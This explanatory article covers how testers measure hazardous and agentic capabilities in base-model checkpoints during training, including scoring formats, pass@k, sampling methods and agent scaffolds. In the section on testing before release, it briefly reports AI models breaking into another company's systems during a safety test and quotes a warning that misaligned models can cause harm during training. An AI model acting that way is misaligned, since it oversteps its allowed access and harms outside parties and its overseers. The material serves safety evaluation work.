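# Eliciting hazardous and agentic capabilities from base-model checkpoints during a training run

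## What is a base-model checkpoint, and why is its ability hard to measure?

A large language model starts out as a program that predicts text. Its developer runs trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) through it and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Pretraining a large model takes weeks or months, and the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way.

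Developers and outside evaluators want to know what a checkpoint could do for someone who set out to use it, especially whether it could help with an attack or carry out long computer tasks alone. Ordinary tests are a poor guide because most of them address the model as an assistant, which a base model has not yet been trained to be. Elicitation is any procedure meant to make a model show an ability it does not show by default. If it takes only a small fraction of the resources needed to train a base model into a finished product, a developer can repeat it at several checkpoints.

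### The stages of a run

*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the training of six open models in unusual detail. The team pretrained the largest, which has about 375 billion weights, on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Apart from short warm-ups, they kept the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, at its peak throughout. This long stretch at a constant rate is called the stable phase. A developer can take any checkpoint from the stable phase and finish it with a short decay, as *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) explains in its account of training a small Tamil model. The older cosine schedule is less flexible because it lowers the rate along a curve whose length the developer must fix in advance.

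The decay is the stage in which the learning rate falls. For the 375-billion-weight model, it came during mid-training, a late part of pretraining that uses a smaller, curated mixture. The K2 Team spent 1.9 trillion tokens on mid-training and lowered the rate to a tenth of its peak over the first 1.1 trillion. The model had therefore processed nearly nine tenths of the text before the lasting fall in the rate began. The order differs between developers. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, describe a model whose learning rate decayed before its developers added any records of agents at work. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "mid-training" has no standard definition and uses it to mean any intermediate phase that is shorter than pretraining but longer than fine-tuning, with more specialised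 data than pretraining.

Mid-training also makes it less clear what counts as a base model. The K2 mixture included instructions, conversations and agent records, which the model still learned by next-token prediction. The K2 Team therefore warn against comparing their mid-training checkpoints directly with outside models, since the checkpoints have an advantage over plain base models and a disadvantage against finished ones.

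Post-training is everything after that. It is mainly supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), which scores the model's own attempts and makes the better ones more likely. SFT on instructions paired with good responses is called instruction tuning. Developers usually begin with SFT, but for their largest model the K2 Team trained five specialists by RL, merged them, and finished with SFT.

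A checkpoint on disk holds the weights and the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. The optimizer keeps running averages from recent steps and needs them to resume training smoothly. The K2 Team wrote a checkpoint about every 250 steps so that they could roll back after a fault. They later deleted most of these, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps for evaluation, or one every 168 billion tokens for the largest model. A tester who only wants to prompt the model can ignore the optimizer state. Someone who wants to train a copy further would prefer to have it, but the K2 Team discarded it halfway through pretraining and recovered by warming the learning rate up again over 1,000 steps.

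### An instruction that a base model mishandles

Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, reports an example from the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike. If a user asks GPT-3, a base model from 2020, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it may well reply with a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old, and then another about the big bang. This is a reasonable continuation, because such requests often appear in lists of similar ones.

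The reply is weak evidence of whether GPT-3 could have produced the explanation. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, gives a complementary example. The prompt "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:" resembles a common pattern in the training text, so a base model may well continue it with "Paris". If the prompt instead asks for the same fact as a data record with one exact field and no other text, the model must satisfy several more constraints, none of which pretraining specifically rewarded. A tester who marks the second response wrong has measured the model's ability to follow a format as well as its knowledge of geography.

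### Four reasons for a low score

The simplest reason a checkpoint fails a task is that it lacks the ability. An early checkpoint may have been trained on too little code to repair a program, in which case no prompt will help. Further training might help, but it changes the model being tested, so a higher score alone doesn't show whether the training revealed the ability or taught it.

An unfamiliar format can hide much of a base model's ability. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compared base models with their instruction-trained versions token by token and found that the two had the same top choice at most positions. It also reports that one fixed prompt containing a few examples significantly narrowed the gap between them, with no change to the weights. The remedies for an unfamiliar format are few-shot prompting (placing solved examples before the question), interfaces designed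 for text completion, and short instruction tuning.

OpenAI took a similar view of its own instruction training in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which describes the procedure as one that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. It reasoned that the procedure could teach little because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. That argument is weaker now, because a small share of a very large run can teach quite a lot. The final SFT of the largest K2 model ran to 330 billion tokens, which is still only about 2% of the tokens before it but is more text than GPT-3 received in its entire pretraining.

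A third possibility is that a high learning rate has left the weights unsettled. Large steps carry the weights back and forth across a good region without settling there, so a stable-phase checkpoint may score below what its training has already made possible. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) compared checkpoints published by the Allen Institute for AI and found that their internal structures differed while the learning rate was high and converged as it dropped to zero. This is evidence about structure rather than test scores. The K2 Team's practice also supports this explanation, since they averaged the last few checkpoints before mid-training, which acts as an implicit learning-rate decay. The remedy is a cooldown branch, a separate copy of the checkpoint trained briefly while its learning rate falls to near zero.

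This effect is hard to isolate in an ordinary run because developers tend to change several things at once. When the decay stage of *Agaram 2.5B* began, the training loss dropped, but the data mixture and the length of the training passages changed at the same time. *Agaram 2.5B* states that the loss curve cannot show how much each change contributed.

Finally, success may be too rare to appear in a few samples. A base model usually produces its output by random sampling, so the same prompt can give one good answer and then nonsense the next nine times. Drawing more samples reveals such an ability, and RL can make the rare successes common if there is a way to score the attempts.

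The effects of these reasons multiply. If a checkpoint solves 10% of tasks when its output is well formed, but its output is well formed only 10% of the time, its measured success rate is 1%. A better prompt or a short round of tuning could raise that to 10%. Drawing 100 samples per task would find many of the same solutions without fixing anything. So a remedy's success does not by itself show what was wrong.

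### Pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. Take a task on which a model makes 20 attempts and succeeds twice. Pass@1 is 10%. For pass@5, imagine drawing five of the 20 attempts at random and asking how often the draw contains a success. With n attempts and c successes, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

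where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Here that gives 1 − 8,568/15,504, or about 45%. The shortcut 1 − 0.9⁵ gives 41%, and it errs on the low side on average when the success rate is itself an estimate from a few attempts.

A few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model that solves a task 31% of the time will still fail eight attempts in a row about 5% of the time.

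Qin and colleagues ran the base model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base eight times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Pass@1 was 7.38% and pass@8 was 24.20%, and the model solved no problem in all eight runs. If the model had had the same 7.38% chance of solving every problem on each run, pass@8 would have been about 46%. The successes were therefore concentrated in a minority of the problems, and the rest were probably well beyond the model's ability in that set-up.

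Pass@k is more relevant to risk than pass@1 when a user can recognise a success. For example, someone writing software with a working test can easily keep sampling until an attempt passes. A novice reading eight different laboratory protocols has no such check, so pass@1 is more relevant there. On multiple-choice questions, pass@k is nearly meaningless, since random guessing among four options yields a pass@8 of 90%.

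### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a test obtained and the score that a stronger, specified effort would obtain from the same starting weights. If S(w, e) is the expected score of weights w under effort e, the gap between a weak effort e₀ and a strong one e₁ is S(w, e₁) − S(w, e₀). If a checkpoint scores 5% on bare questions, 20% after short instruction tuning and 40% after full post-training, its gap is 15 percentage points relative to the tuning and 35 relative to full post-training. The gap is defined only relative to a specified effort, because someone may always find a better method later.

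A capability result should therefore include a description of the elicitation effort. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is a claim about a testing configuration. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) is a good example of reporting this effort. It states two SFT budgets, 33 billion and 100 billion tokens, and adds that the larger one was close to saturation. Small differences in effort also matter. *ZGCM-1* (2026) compares checkpoints of an open model after the same short SFT, but reports that the last checkpoint received three passes over the data while the earlier ones received two. Some of the last checkpoint's lead may come from the extra pass.

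### Hazardous and agentic capabilities

Hazardous capabilities are those that would give serious help to someone planning a biological, chemical or cyber attack. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers a usable test of whether the help is serious: the skill must materially weaken a constraint on a credible path to harm. Agentic capabilities are those needed for many-step work with tools, such as searching a code repository, editing a file, running the tests and revising the edit when they fail. These capabilities are useful in themselves and dangerous only in some settings.

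Short questions are well suited to testing biological and chemical knowledge. A tester can give them to a base model as text to complete, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to each multiple-choice answer. Neither method requires the model to follow instructions. Even so, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, cautions in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* that a benchmark might not be informative on an early-stage model before fine-tuning.

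A good score on questions also does not establish that a model can help someone cause harm. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virus-related laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a 153-participant laboratory trial of models from mid-2025, which found no significant effect on whether participants completed the multistage work. Such trials need a model that a novice can talk to, so they cannot use a raw checkpoint.

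Agentic tests need an environment and a scaffold, the program that runs the model's commands, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. Errors accumulate over a long task. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes, it will complete a 20-step task only 36% of the time. Formatting problems are also worse than in question-answering tests, because standard scaffolds are built for chat-trained models. Qin and colleagues report that base models placed directly in these scaffolds often produce malformed or unstable output. A checkpoint can therefore do well on question-answering tests and score near zero on agentic ones. Measuring cyber capability requires both kinds of test, because an attack takes knowledge of vulnerabilities and a long sequence of commands.

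### Why anyone tests before the run ends

Testing just before release would be simpler and may be enough for risks that arise only once the public has access, but a model's weights can be stolen before then. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, points out that without strong security, trained weights remain a risk even if the developer never trains them further, and recommends testing earlier. A model may also cause harm itself before release. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a safety test in July 2026, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation group Apollo Research, argued that "a smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already" (quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

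Testing during training also helps developers decide whether to continue. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that company policies include commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready. Developers can keep such a commitment only if someone notices the capability in time. The European Union's code of practice also calls for tests during development.

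A checkpoint's score as it stands is the wrong number for both purposes, because a thief could train the weights further. Post-training the largest K2 model took 13.3 days of running time, not counting data preparation. Someone who stole its last mid-training checkpoint and had comparable hardware and data would have needed about two weeks of training to reach the finished model.

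## What can prompting alone show about a checkpoint?

Elicitation takes the least compute when testers leave the model's weights unchanged and vary only the prompt or how they sample text from the model. This requires running the model but no training.

### Scoring an answer by its probability

A base model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. A tester can use these probabilities to mark a multiple-choice question without asking the model to write anything. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing base models, gives the example of a school science question about what Earth's core is mainly made of, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. The tester gives the model the question followed by "Answer:", appends "basalt" and multiplies the probabilities of that word's tokens. The tester then does the same for the other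 options and marks the question correct if "iron" has the highest score.

Ranking answers by total probability puts long ones at a disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies in another number below one. Suppose the right option, "an alloy of iron and nickel", had a probability of 1 in 10,000, while "quartz" had 1 in 100. Quartz would rank higher. Dividing the natural logarithm of each probability by the number of characters gives −9.21/27 = −0.34 for the alloy and −4.61/6 = −0.77 for quartz, so the alloy ranks higher. Another correction divides the answer's probability by the probability of the same words after "Answer:" with no question. This helps when the right answer is an unusual phrase, such as "whirlpool bath" instead of "bathtub". Gu and colleagues tried these corrections on 15 base models and found that the best one varied by benchmark, so they used a fixed correction for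 each benchmark.

Full-answer scoring fails on options like "none of the above" because the prompt never shows the other options. The tester can instead list the options with letters in the prompt, as in a multiple-choice exam, and compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". Strong models score much higher in this format. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gu and colleagues measured 93.7% for Llama-3-70B with letters and 69.0% with full answers.

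### Why early checkpoints fail the letter format

To answer a multiple-choice question by letter, a model must tie an answer to its label, a skill that *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) calls symbol binding. Models differ widely in this skill. The paper suggests that training on code helps, because programs often refer to items by a key or a position in a list.

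An early checkpoint may not yet be able to answer multiple-choice questions by letter. Gu and colleagues followed OLMo-7B-0424, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic and professional subjects. Its letter scores stayed at chance until about 400 billion training tokens, while full-answer scoring already gave a useful signal. Later in the run, the full-answer score levelled off and the letter score overtook it. A tester who used only letters would have seen an ability appear suddenly at about 400 billion tokens, though much of the change was in the model's ability to use the format.

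*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) isolates the format with a toy task in which the prompt contains the right colour and the model only has to give its letter. On this task, a related OLMo model went from near chance to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. Models that failed the task could still copy the colour perfectly. The problem can persist after fine-tuning. *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes a tuned 3-billion-parameter model that, when told to reply with one letter, kept writing paragraphs containing the right answer until its developers added training data for that skill.

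The better format also depends on the task. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on 22 models, with no solved examples in the prompt. Average accuracy on MMLU was 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with full answers. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, it was 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with full answers. Gu and colleagues recommend running both formats and keeping the higher score, which takes little enough compute to do at every checkpoint.

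For few-shot prompting, Gu and colleagues use five hand-picked examples per benchmark and balance the answer letters. Such examples show the model what kind of text should come next, but they do not reliably supply a missing skill. The OLMo checkpoints that failed the colour task before step 80,000 did so even with three solved examples in the prompt. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, models given ten examples in the worse format often still scored lower than they did in the better one.

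### Bits per byte, and noise between neighbouring checkpoints

Accuracy misses progress that has not yet changed which option comes first. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from one in a million to one in a thousand while a wrong option stays at one in a hundred. The model gets the question wrong both times. Bits per byte captures the improvement:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(reference answer | question) / length of the answer in bytes.

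Lower is better. For a 20-byte answer, the example is a fall from about 1.0 to about 0.5.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on a later family of open models, describes a suite of 43 tasks for base models. The suite has an easy version, scored in bits per byte, for small models whose accuracy is still at chance, and a main version for the full run. The team checked both versions on models whose training compute ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations. In every task family, small models could be told apart by their scores on the easy version, and large models still had room to improve on the main version.

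Bits per byte does not convert into a success rate. At 0.3 bits per byte, a 500-byte worked solution has a probability of 2⁻¹⁵⁰, so the model will almost certainly never write that exact text, though it may often solve the problem in other words. The measure can also improve because the model has learned the general style of the answers, which makes wrong answers in that style more likely too. It is therefore better evidence that something is developing than of what the model can do.

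Scores on any measure fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied by up to 1.7 percentage points across its last 30 checkpoints. They define a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of such scores divided by their mean, and its signal as the largest difference between any two comparable models, also divided by the mean. The ratio of signal to noise correlated at 0.79 with how often a ranking of small models held for larger ones, but neither signal nor noise correlated well alone. They also found that likelihood measures were generally more reliable than accuracy, and that averaging scores over several checkpoints helped.

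*Olmo 3* used this method to prune its suite. It dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to swing between predicting the more common answer and the rarer one. It also moved a noisy code-prediction test out of the average and drew more samples per problem on coding tasks. In a hazard test, a one-point rise between two checkpoints is not evidence of a real change, so a tester should look at several checkpoints in a row.

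### Imitating instruction tuning with a prompt

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) tested whether a prompted base model would write useful replies, which multiple-choice questions can't show. It used a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens containing a description of a helpful assistant and three example answers in an assistant's style. GPT-4 graded most aspects of the replies on a scale of 1 to 5. The prompt raised the average score of the base model Llama-2-7B from 2.90 to 4.33, close to the 4.47 of its chat-trained version. The prompted Mistral-7B base model scored 4.63, higher than the official tuned version's 4.44. The open models, including the prompted ones, remained weak at mathematics and coding. According to the paper, these skills and interactive agents may still need tuning.

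Later comparisons were less favourable. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) gave the same prompt to more models and scored them on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations graded out of 10. Base GPT-4 scored 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second, against 8.96 and 9.03 for the finished GPT-4. The average gap between the base and tuned models was only 0.09 for Llama-2-70B but 2.34 for Llama-3-70B, which is worrying for anyone who wants to rely on the method. One likely reason is that post-training improved between the two generations. Adding more examples raised scores until somewhere between 10 and 30 examples, after which scores levelled off below those of the tuned models.

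Some of the prompt's apparent success came from the settings used to generate text. Zhao and colleagues found that Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 with no examples, against 7.00 with the full prompt, when it always chose the most probable next token and was penalized for repetition. The base model was much more sensitive to these settings than the tuned model. A tester who uses the usual chat-model settings may badly underestimate a checkpoint's capabilities.

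Changing the first word of a base model's answer can also raise its score. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base with an RL-trained version on 120 problems from AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest. The RL-trained model usually opened with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word raised its pass@1 from 10.00% to 13.23%, about 35% of the gain from RL. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) traces such effects to associations in the training text, and tested this explanation by editing the text and retraining. Zhang and colleagues took their word from the finished model, which doesn't exist yet during a training run, so a developer would have to search its own training data for a good opening.

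### Sampling more, and sampling differently

Repeated sampling has diminishing returns. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites evidence that, in several domains with automatic checking, the share of problems solved at least once grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. On the AIME problems, Zhang and colleagues found that 16 samples raised the base model's score from 10% to 30%, above the 19.3% the RL-trained model scored with one attempt. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 16 base-model samples solved 82.9% and one attempt by the RL-trained model solved 84.4%, so the AIME result is not a general rule for predicting what RL will achieve.

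Someone without a checker still has to pick out the right sample. Majority voting is a good, simple way to do this when answers are short, and *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports a case where majority voting beat RL on MATH-500. Voting fails when the model's most common answer is wrong.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) instead changes which complete answers the model tends to produce. Its method, power sampling, raises the probability of each whole answer to a power α and rescales, so that likely answers become much more likely. Lowering the temperature, the more familiar method, sharpens each token choice separately. The two methods can exceed or fall short of each other for a given first token. For example, if one answer starts with token a and has probability 0.4, and three others start with b and have probability 0.2 each, then with α = 2, lowering the temperature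 weights a and b by 0.4² and 0.6², so the model picks a first 31% of the time. Power sampling weights them by 0.4² and 3 × 0.2², so the model picks a first 57% of the time. Power sampling therefore favours a first token that leads to one likely answer over one that leads to several less likely answers.

No one can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate. They generate text in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block they pick a random earlier position, regenerate everything from there, and accept or reject the new version by a rule that depends on how likely the two versions are. They repeat this ten times per block with α = 4. Their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent, were:

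| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (coding) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| RL on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling came close to RL on mathematics and beat it on coding, which the RL had not covered. But sampling at low temperature, which takes no extra compute, gave about two thirds of the RL gain on MATH-500. The figures also warrant some caution. The ordinary-sampling scores for HumanEval and GPQA are identical to those listed for a different Qwen model, which may be a copying error. And one of the three "base" models in the study, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, had already been instruction-tuned.

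Karan and Du estimate that the method uses 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary generation on MATH-500. At a fixed block size, the total grows with the square of the answer's length, so long tasks would require much more compute. *Power-SMC* (2026) reaches similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

In a stricter re-test, Zhang and colleagues compared power sampling with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, already a fairly sharp setting, and found smaller gains of 2.35 to 3.50 points on MATH-500 across three base models. On the harder AIME problems they found no consistent gain, and the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. RL still did much better on both benchmarks. Altered sampling therefore seems to make a model more reliable on problems it can already solve fairly often, but to help little with problems at the edge of its ability.

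### Does a near-chance score show that an ability is absent?

A chance-level score usually doesn't show that a checkpoint lacks a capability. Early in OLMo's training, its MMLU scores were at chance when it was scored on answer letters, but scoring the full answers gave a signal from the same weights. Sampling can make a similar difference. In Karan and Du's results, it raised Phi-3.5-mini-instruct's score on GPQA Diamond from 27.3% to 36.4%, where guessing earns about 25%. That test has only 198 questions, so a score near 25% has a standard error of about three points, and a model whose true accuracy is 30% could easily look as if it were guessing.

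A low score is more informative when the tester has ruled out other explanations. An ability is probably out of reach of prompting if the checkpoint passes a control such as the colour task, scores near chance in both answer formats and never succeeds across many samples, and if bits per byte has not improved over several checkpoints. These results are still weak evidence about what training could do, since fine-tuning can change the point in a run at which an ability appears.

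### What a prompted success establishes

A success is stronger evidence than a failure. Prompting does not change the weights, so the test cannot have trained the ability into them, and anyone with a copy of the checkpoint could repeat the procedure. The score is a lower bound on what the checkpoint can do on those questions, provided that the prompt does not give away the answers and the tester did not try dozens of prompts and report only the highest score. *Olmo 3* held back four benchmarks until the model was finished, to guard against tuning a suite to its own questions.

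Correct answers are weaker evidence of a general skill when the test questions appeared in the training text, a problem known as contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found evidence of contamination for Qwen2.5 models on widely used mathematics benchmarks, including MATH-500. This matters for Karan and Du's best results because power sampling favours high-probability text, which includes memorised solutions. *Olmo 3* describes a milder form of the problem, in which question-and-answer data has an outsized effect on scores. A jump in scores when such data enters the training mixture may therefore partly reflect practice at the test format.

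How much it matters that a model has memorized an answer depends on what the test is for. If the test is meant to show whether a model can supply a dangerous fact, it makes little difference whether the fact came from a textbook or a leaked exam, as long as the model can state it when the question is reworded. Testing skill at solving new problems requires problems the model hasn't seen. *Reasoning or Memorization?* generates new arithmetic questions of any chosen length for this purpose, but writing new problems is much harder in laboratory science than in arithmetic, where it is easy.

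## Can a base model carry out agent tasks without chat training?

Testers have mostly avoided running base models as agents because a single malformed command can end a task. Instead, they have used static tests of parts of an agent's work, which don't let the model act.

### Turning agent records into questions

Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) build *APTBench* from records of agents that completed a task. Each record lists the agent's reasoning, its commands and the output of each command. The researchers cut a record off at some step, show the base model everything before the cut, and ask for the next step.

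If several next steps would be reasonable, the question is multiple choice, and the right answer is the step the agent actually took. The wrong answers are either deliberately corrupted versions of that step or steps from later in the record that don't make sense yet. For instance, an agent that has just edited a file should rerun the script that reproduces the bug, and a wrong option might be to repair a function it has not yet examined. If the next step is a short command, the model writes it out, and only an exact match counts. Most prompts include three solved examples. The benchmark has 3,727 questions on software engineering and 2,255 on deep research (searching the web and writing up the findings).

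Qin and colleagues built APTBench because ordinary benchmarks predicted agent ability poorly. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by about 30 points on the software problems of SWE-bench Verified after post-training. The APTBench scores of base models correlated much better with the later agent scores of their finished versions. *Before They Can Solve*, an NVIDIA study by Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), repeated the comparison on ten models, eight of which *APTBench* had not covered. It found rank correlations of 0.88 for the software questions and 0.90 for the research questions, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. Since the research questions predicted software repair at least as well as the software questions did, the benchmark may be measuring a model's general quality more than any particular agent skill.

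The NVIDIA team also audited 1,682 of the software questions and judged 43.2% invalid, because the marked answer was wrong or was not the only right one. In one question, two options had identical wording but only one counted as correct. The correlations were high despite these errors, so the benchmark still seems useful for ranking models. But a score of 50%, for example, is hard to interpret as a level of ability.

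Format problems can also affect static questions. On writing the next command in a software repair, the base model GLM-4.5 scored 0.00%, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 26.97%. A formatting failure, or trouble with prompts that run to tens of thousands of tokens, is a more likely explanation than a complete lack of ability.

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) uses a regression to predict a model's agent scores from about 100 items chosen from ordinary benchmarks instead of agent tasks. Across 14 models, the predictions were off by about four points on average. The method needs a set of models whose agent scores are already known.

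*APTBench* justified its approach by claiming that it was not feasible to test base models end to end on real multi-turn agent tasks, because they struggle with complex instructions and long interactions.

### The likelihood of code and agent records

A second substitute is to measure the probability the base model assigns to a record of a competent agent's work, in bits per byte, which doesn't require the model to generate an answer. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report from IQuest Research on an open model for command-line work, uses this measure on held-out agent records to track progress through pretraining and mid-training. Other reports apply it to code and documents. For example, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compares three base models on internal documentation, private code and academic material.

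*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Chan, Shalaby and colleagues, 2026) describes how the coding-tool company Cursor chose an open model to train into an agent. One of its three tests measured the likelihood each model assigned to Cursor's private code, which no outside model should have been trained on. DeepSeek V3.2 did best on this test, but Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 for its general strength and because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. Cursor ignored agent benchmarks at this stage because RL can change agent abilities drastically. That is a good reason not to use a base model's agent score to predict the finished product, but it matters less to someone who wants to know what the checkpoint can do now.

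Most steps in an agent record are routine, and a model that predicts them well may only be good at imitating the agent that wrote them. Yu and colleagues therefore look for the decisive step by replaying a successful record, running the task's tests after the code changes, and finding the first change that makes the tests pass. Across ten base models, bits per byte on this one action had a rank correlation of 0.964 with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.915 when averaged over all steps. Both correlations are high, but with ten models the difference between them is only weak evidence that the decisive step is the better predictor.

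In the same study, likelihood ranked the base models well but barely distinguished working repairs from broken ones. The team gave each model the decisive action and three alternatives that failed the tests. On questions from DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, the option with the fewest bits per byte was correct 26.9% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. The same models reached 41.1% when they saw all four options together, reasoned briefly and picked a letter.

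In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect this kind of problem. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model. They prove that if a model of the usual design predicts one sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another that it predicts wrongly despite giving it very low perplexity.

Yu and colleagues also gave each model the full record of another agent's work up to the decisive step, then let it take three steps of its own. By that point the other agent had done the exploring and often much of the editing. With 32 attempts per task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base solved 45.8% of 120 DeepSWE tasks. When they ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified from the task description alone, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base solved 20.2% of the tasks and the other five solved none.

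### Running the base model itself

In the same month, October 2026, Qin and colleagues published a method for end-to-end testing, which almost the same team had called infeasible. The method, Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation (ASAP), changes only the text that passes between the model and the scaffold, not the model's weights. Because a base model continues documents, ASAP presents the agent's work as a document for it to continue.

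The document is a kind of shell log. Each step has a heading, "Thinking", followed by a few sentences of reasoning and then a command between two XML tags. The model writes from the heading onward, and the scaffold stops it at the closing command tag. The scaffold then runs the command, pastes the output between another pair of tags, adds a new heading and has the model continue. There is no system prompt or chat template. The model has probably seen many pages of text with headings, code and output, so it should be able to continue a log like this fairly naturally.

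Stopping a base model at the end of the command matters because otherwise it will often keep generating text and make up the command's output.

For each task, ASAP starts the log with the first three steps from a record made by another, instruction-trained model, and the base model continues from step four. Every base model gets the same three steps for a given task. These steps show the format and how the work proceeds from step to step, and they may reveal the layout of the code or open a relevant file. Qin and colleagues checked that the steps did not contain the solution. They limited the opening to three steps because some of the longer ones they tried included parts of the correct repair.

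The scaffold intervenes in two situations. If the model submits before changing any source file, the scaffold rejects the submission with a short hint that at least one file needs an edit. If the model keeps repeating a command, the scaffold blocks the repeat and suggests a different approach. A second lapse of the same kind ends the attempt. Otherwise, an attempt ends when the model submits or reaches the 30-step limit.

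Suppose a small program library has a function, `parse_duration`, that should turn "1h30m" into 90 minutes but returns 60.

| Step | Source | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Borrowed | List the files | `duration.py`, `test_duration.py` and others |
| 2 | Borrowed | Search for `parse_duration` | Found in `duration.py` |
| 3 | Borrowed | Print `duration.py` | A loop that adds up hours and minutes, with `return` inside it |
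| 4 | Base model | Try the function on "1h30m" | 60 |
| 5 | Base model | Submit | Refused, with the hint to edit a source file |
| 6 | Base model | Move `return` out of the loop | No output |
| 7 | Base model | Run the tests | All pass |
| 8 | Base model | Submit | The attempt ends |

The benchmark's own tests then check whether the repair works. If the model had submitted again at step 6 without making an edit, the scaffold would have accepted an empty answer and the attempt would have failed. In this example, the borrowed steps helped by displaying the faulty file, but the base model still had to identify the fault, fix it and check the fix.

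### Results on six base models

Qin and colleagues ran six open base models eight times on each task. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, run with both the SWE-agent and OpenHands scaffolds; Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks; and BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions that require searching. The table gives pass@1, with pass@8 in brackets, in per cent.

| Base model | SWE-bench, SWE-agent | SWE-bench, OpenHands | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | BrowseComp-Plus |
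|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 (24.2) | 4.0 (14.4) | 13.8 (20.2) | 17.4 (32.9) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 (46.6) | 33.0 (55.4) | 19.8 (30.3) | 20.5 (34.9) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2 (56.2) | 39.2 (61.8) | 26.7 (44.9) | 26.3 (43.0) |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.1 (23.0) | 4.7 (18.2) | 12.5 (20.2) | 14.6 (30.7) |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 (41.4) | 19.7 (44.8) | 16.0 (33.7) | 23.3 (37.5) |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 (59.4) | 37.5 (60.8) | 25.8 (41.6) | 29.4 (46.5) |

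Every model solved a meaningful share of every benchmark, so the claim that agent tasks are infeasible for base models no longer holds in general. The best two, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and MiMo-V2.5, were also fairly consistent. With SWE-agent, MiMo-V2.5 solved 82 of the 500 software problems in all eight attempts and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 67, while the older Qwen3-30B-A3B solved none in all eight.

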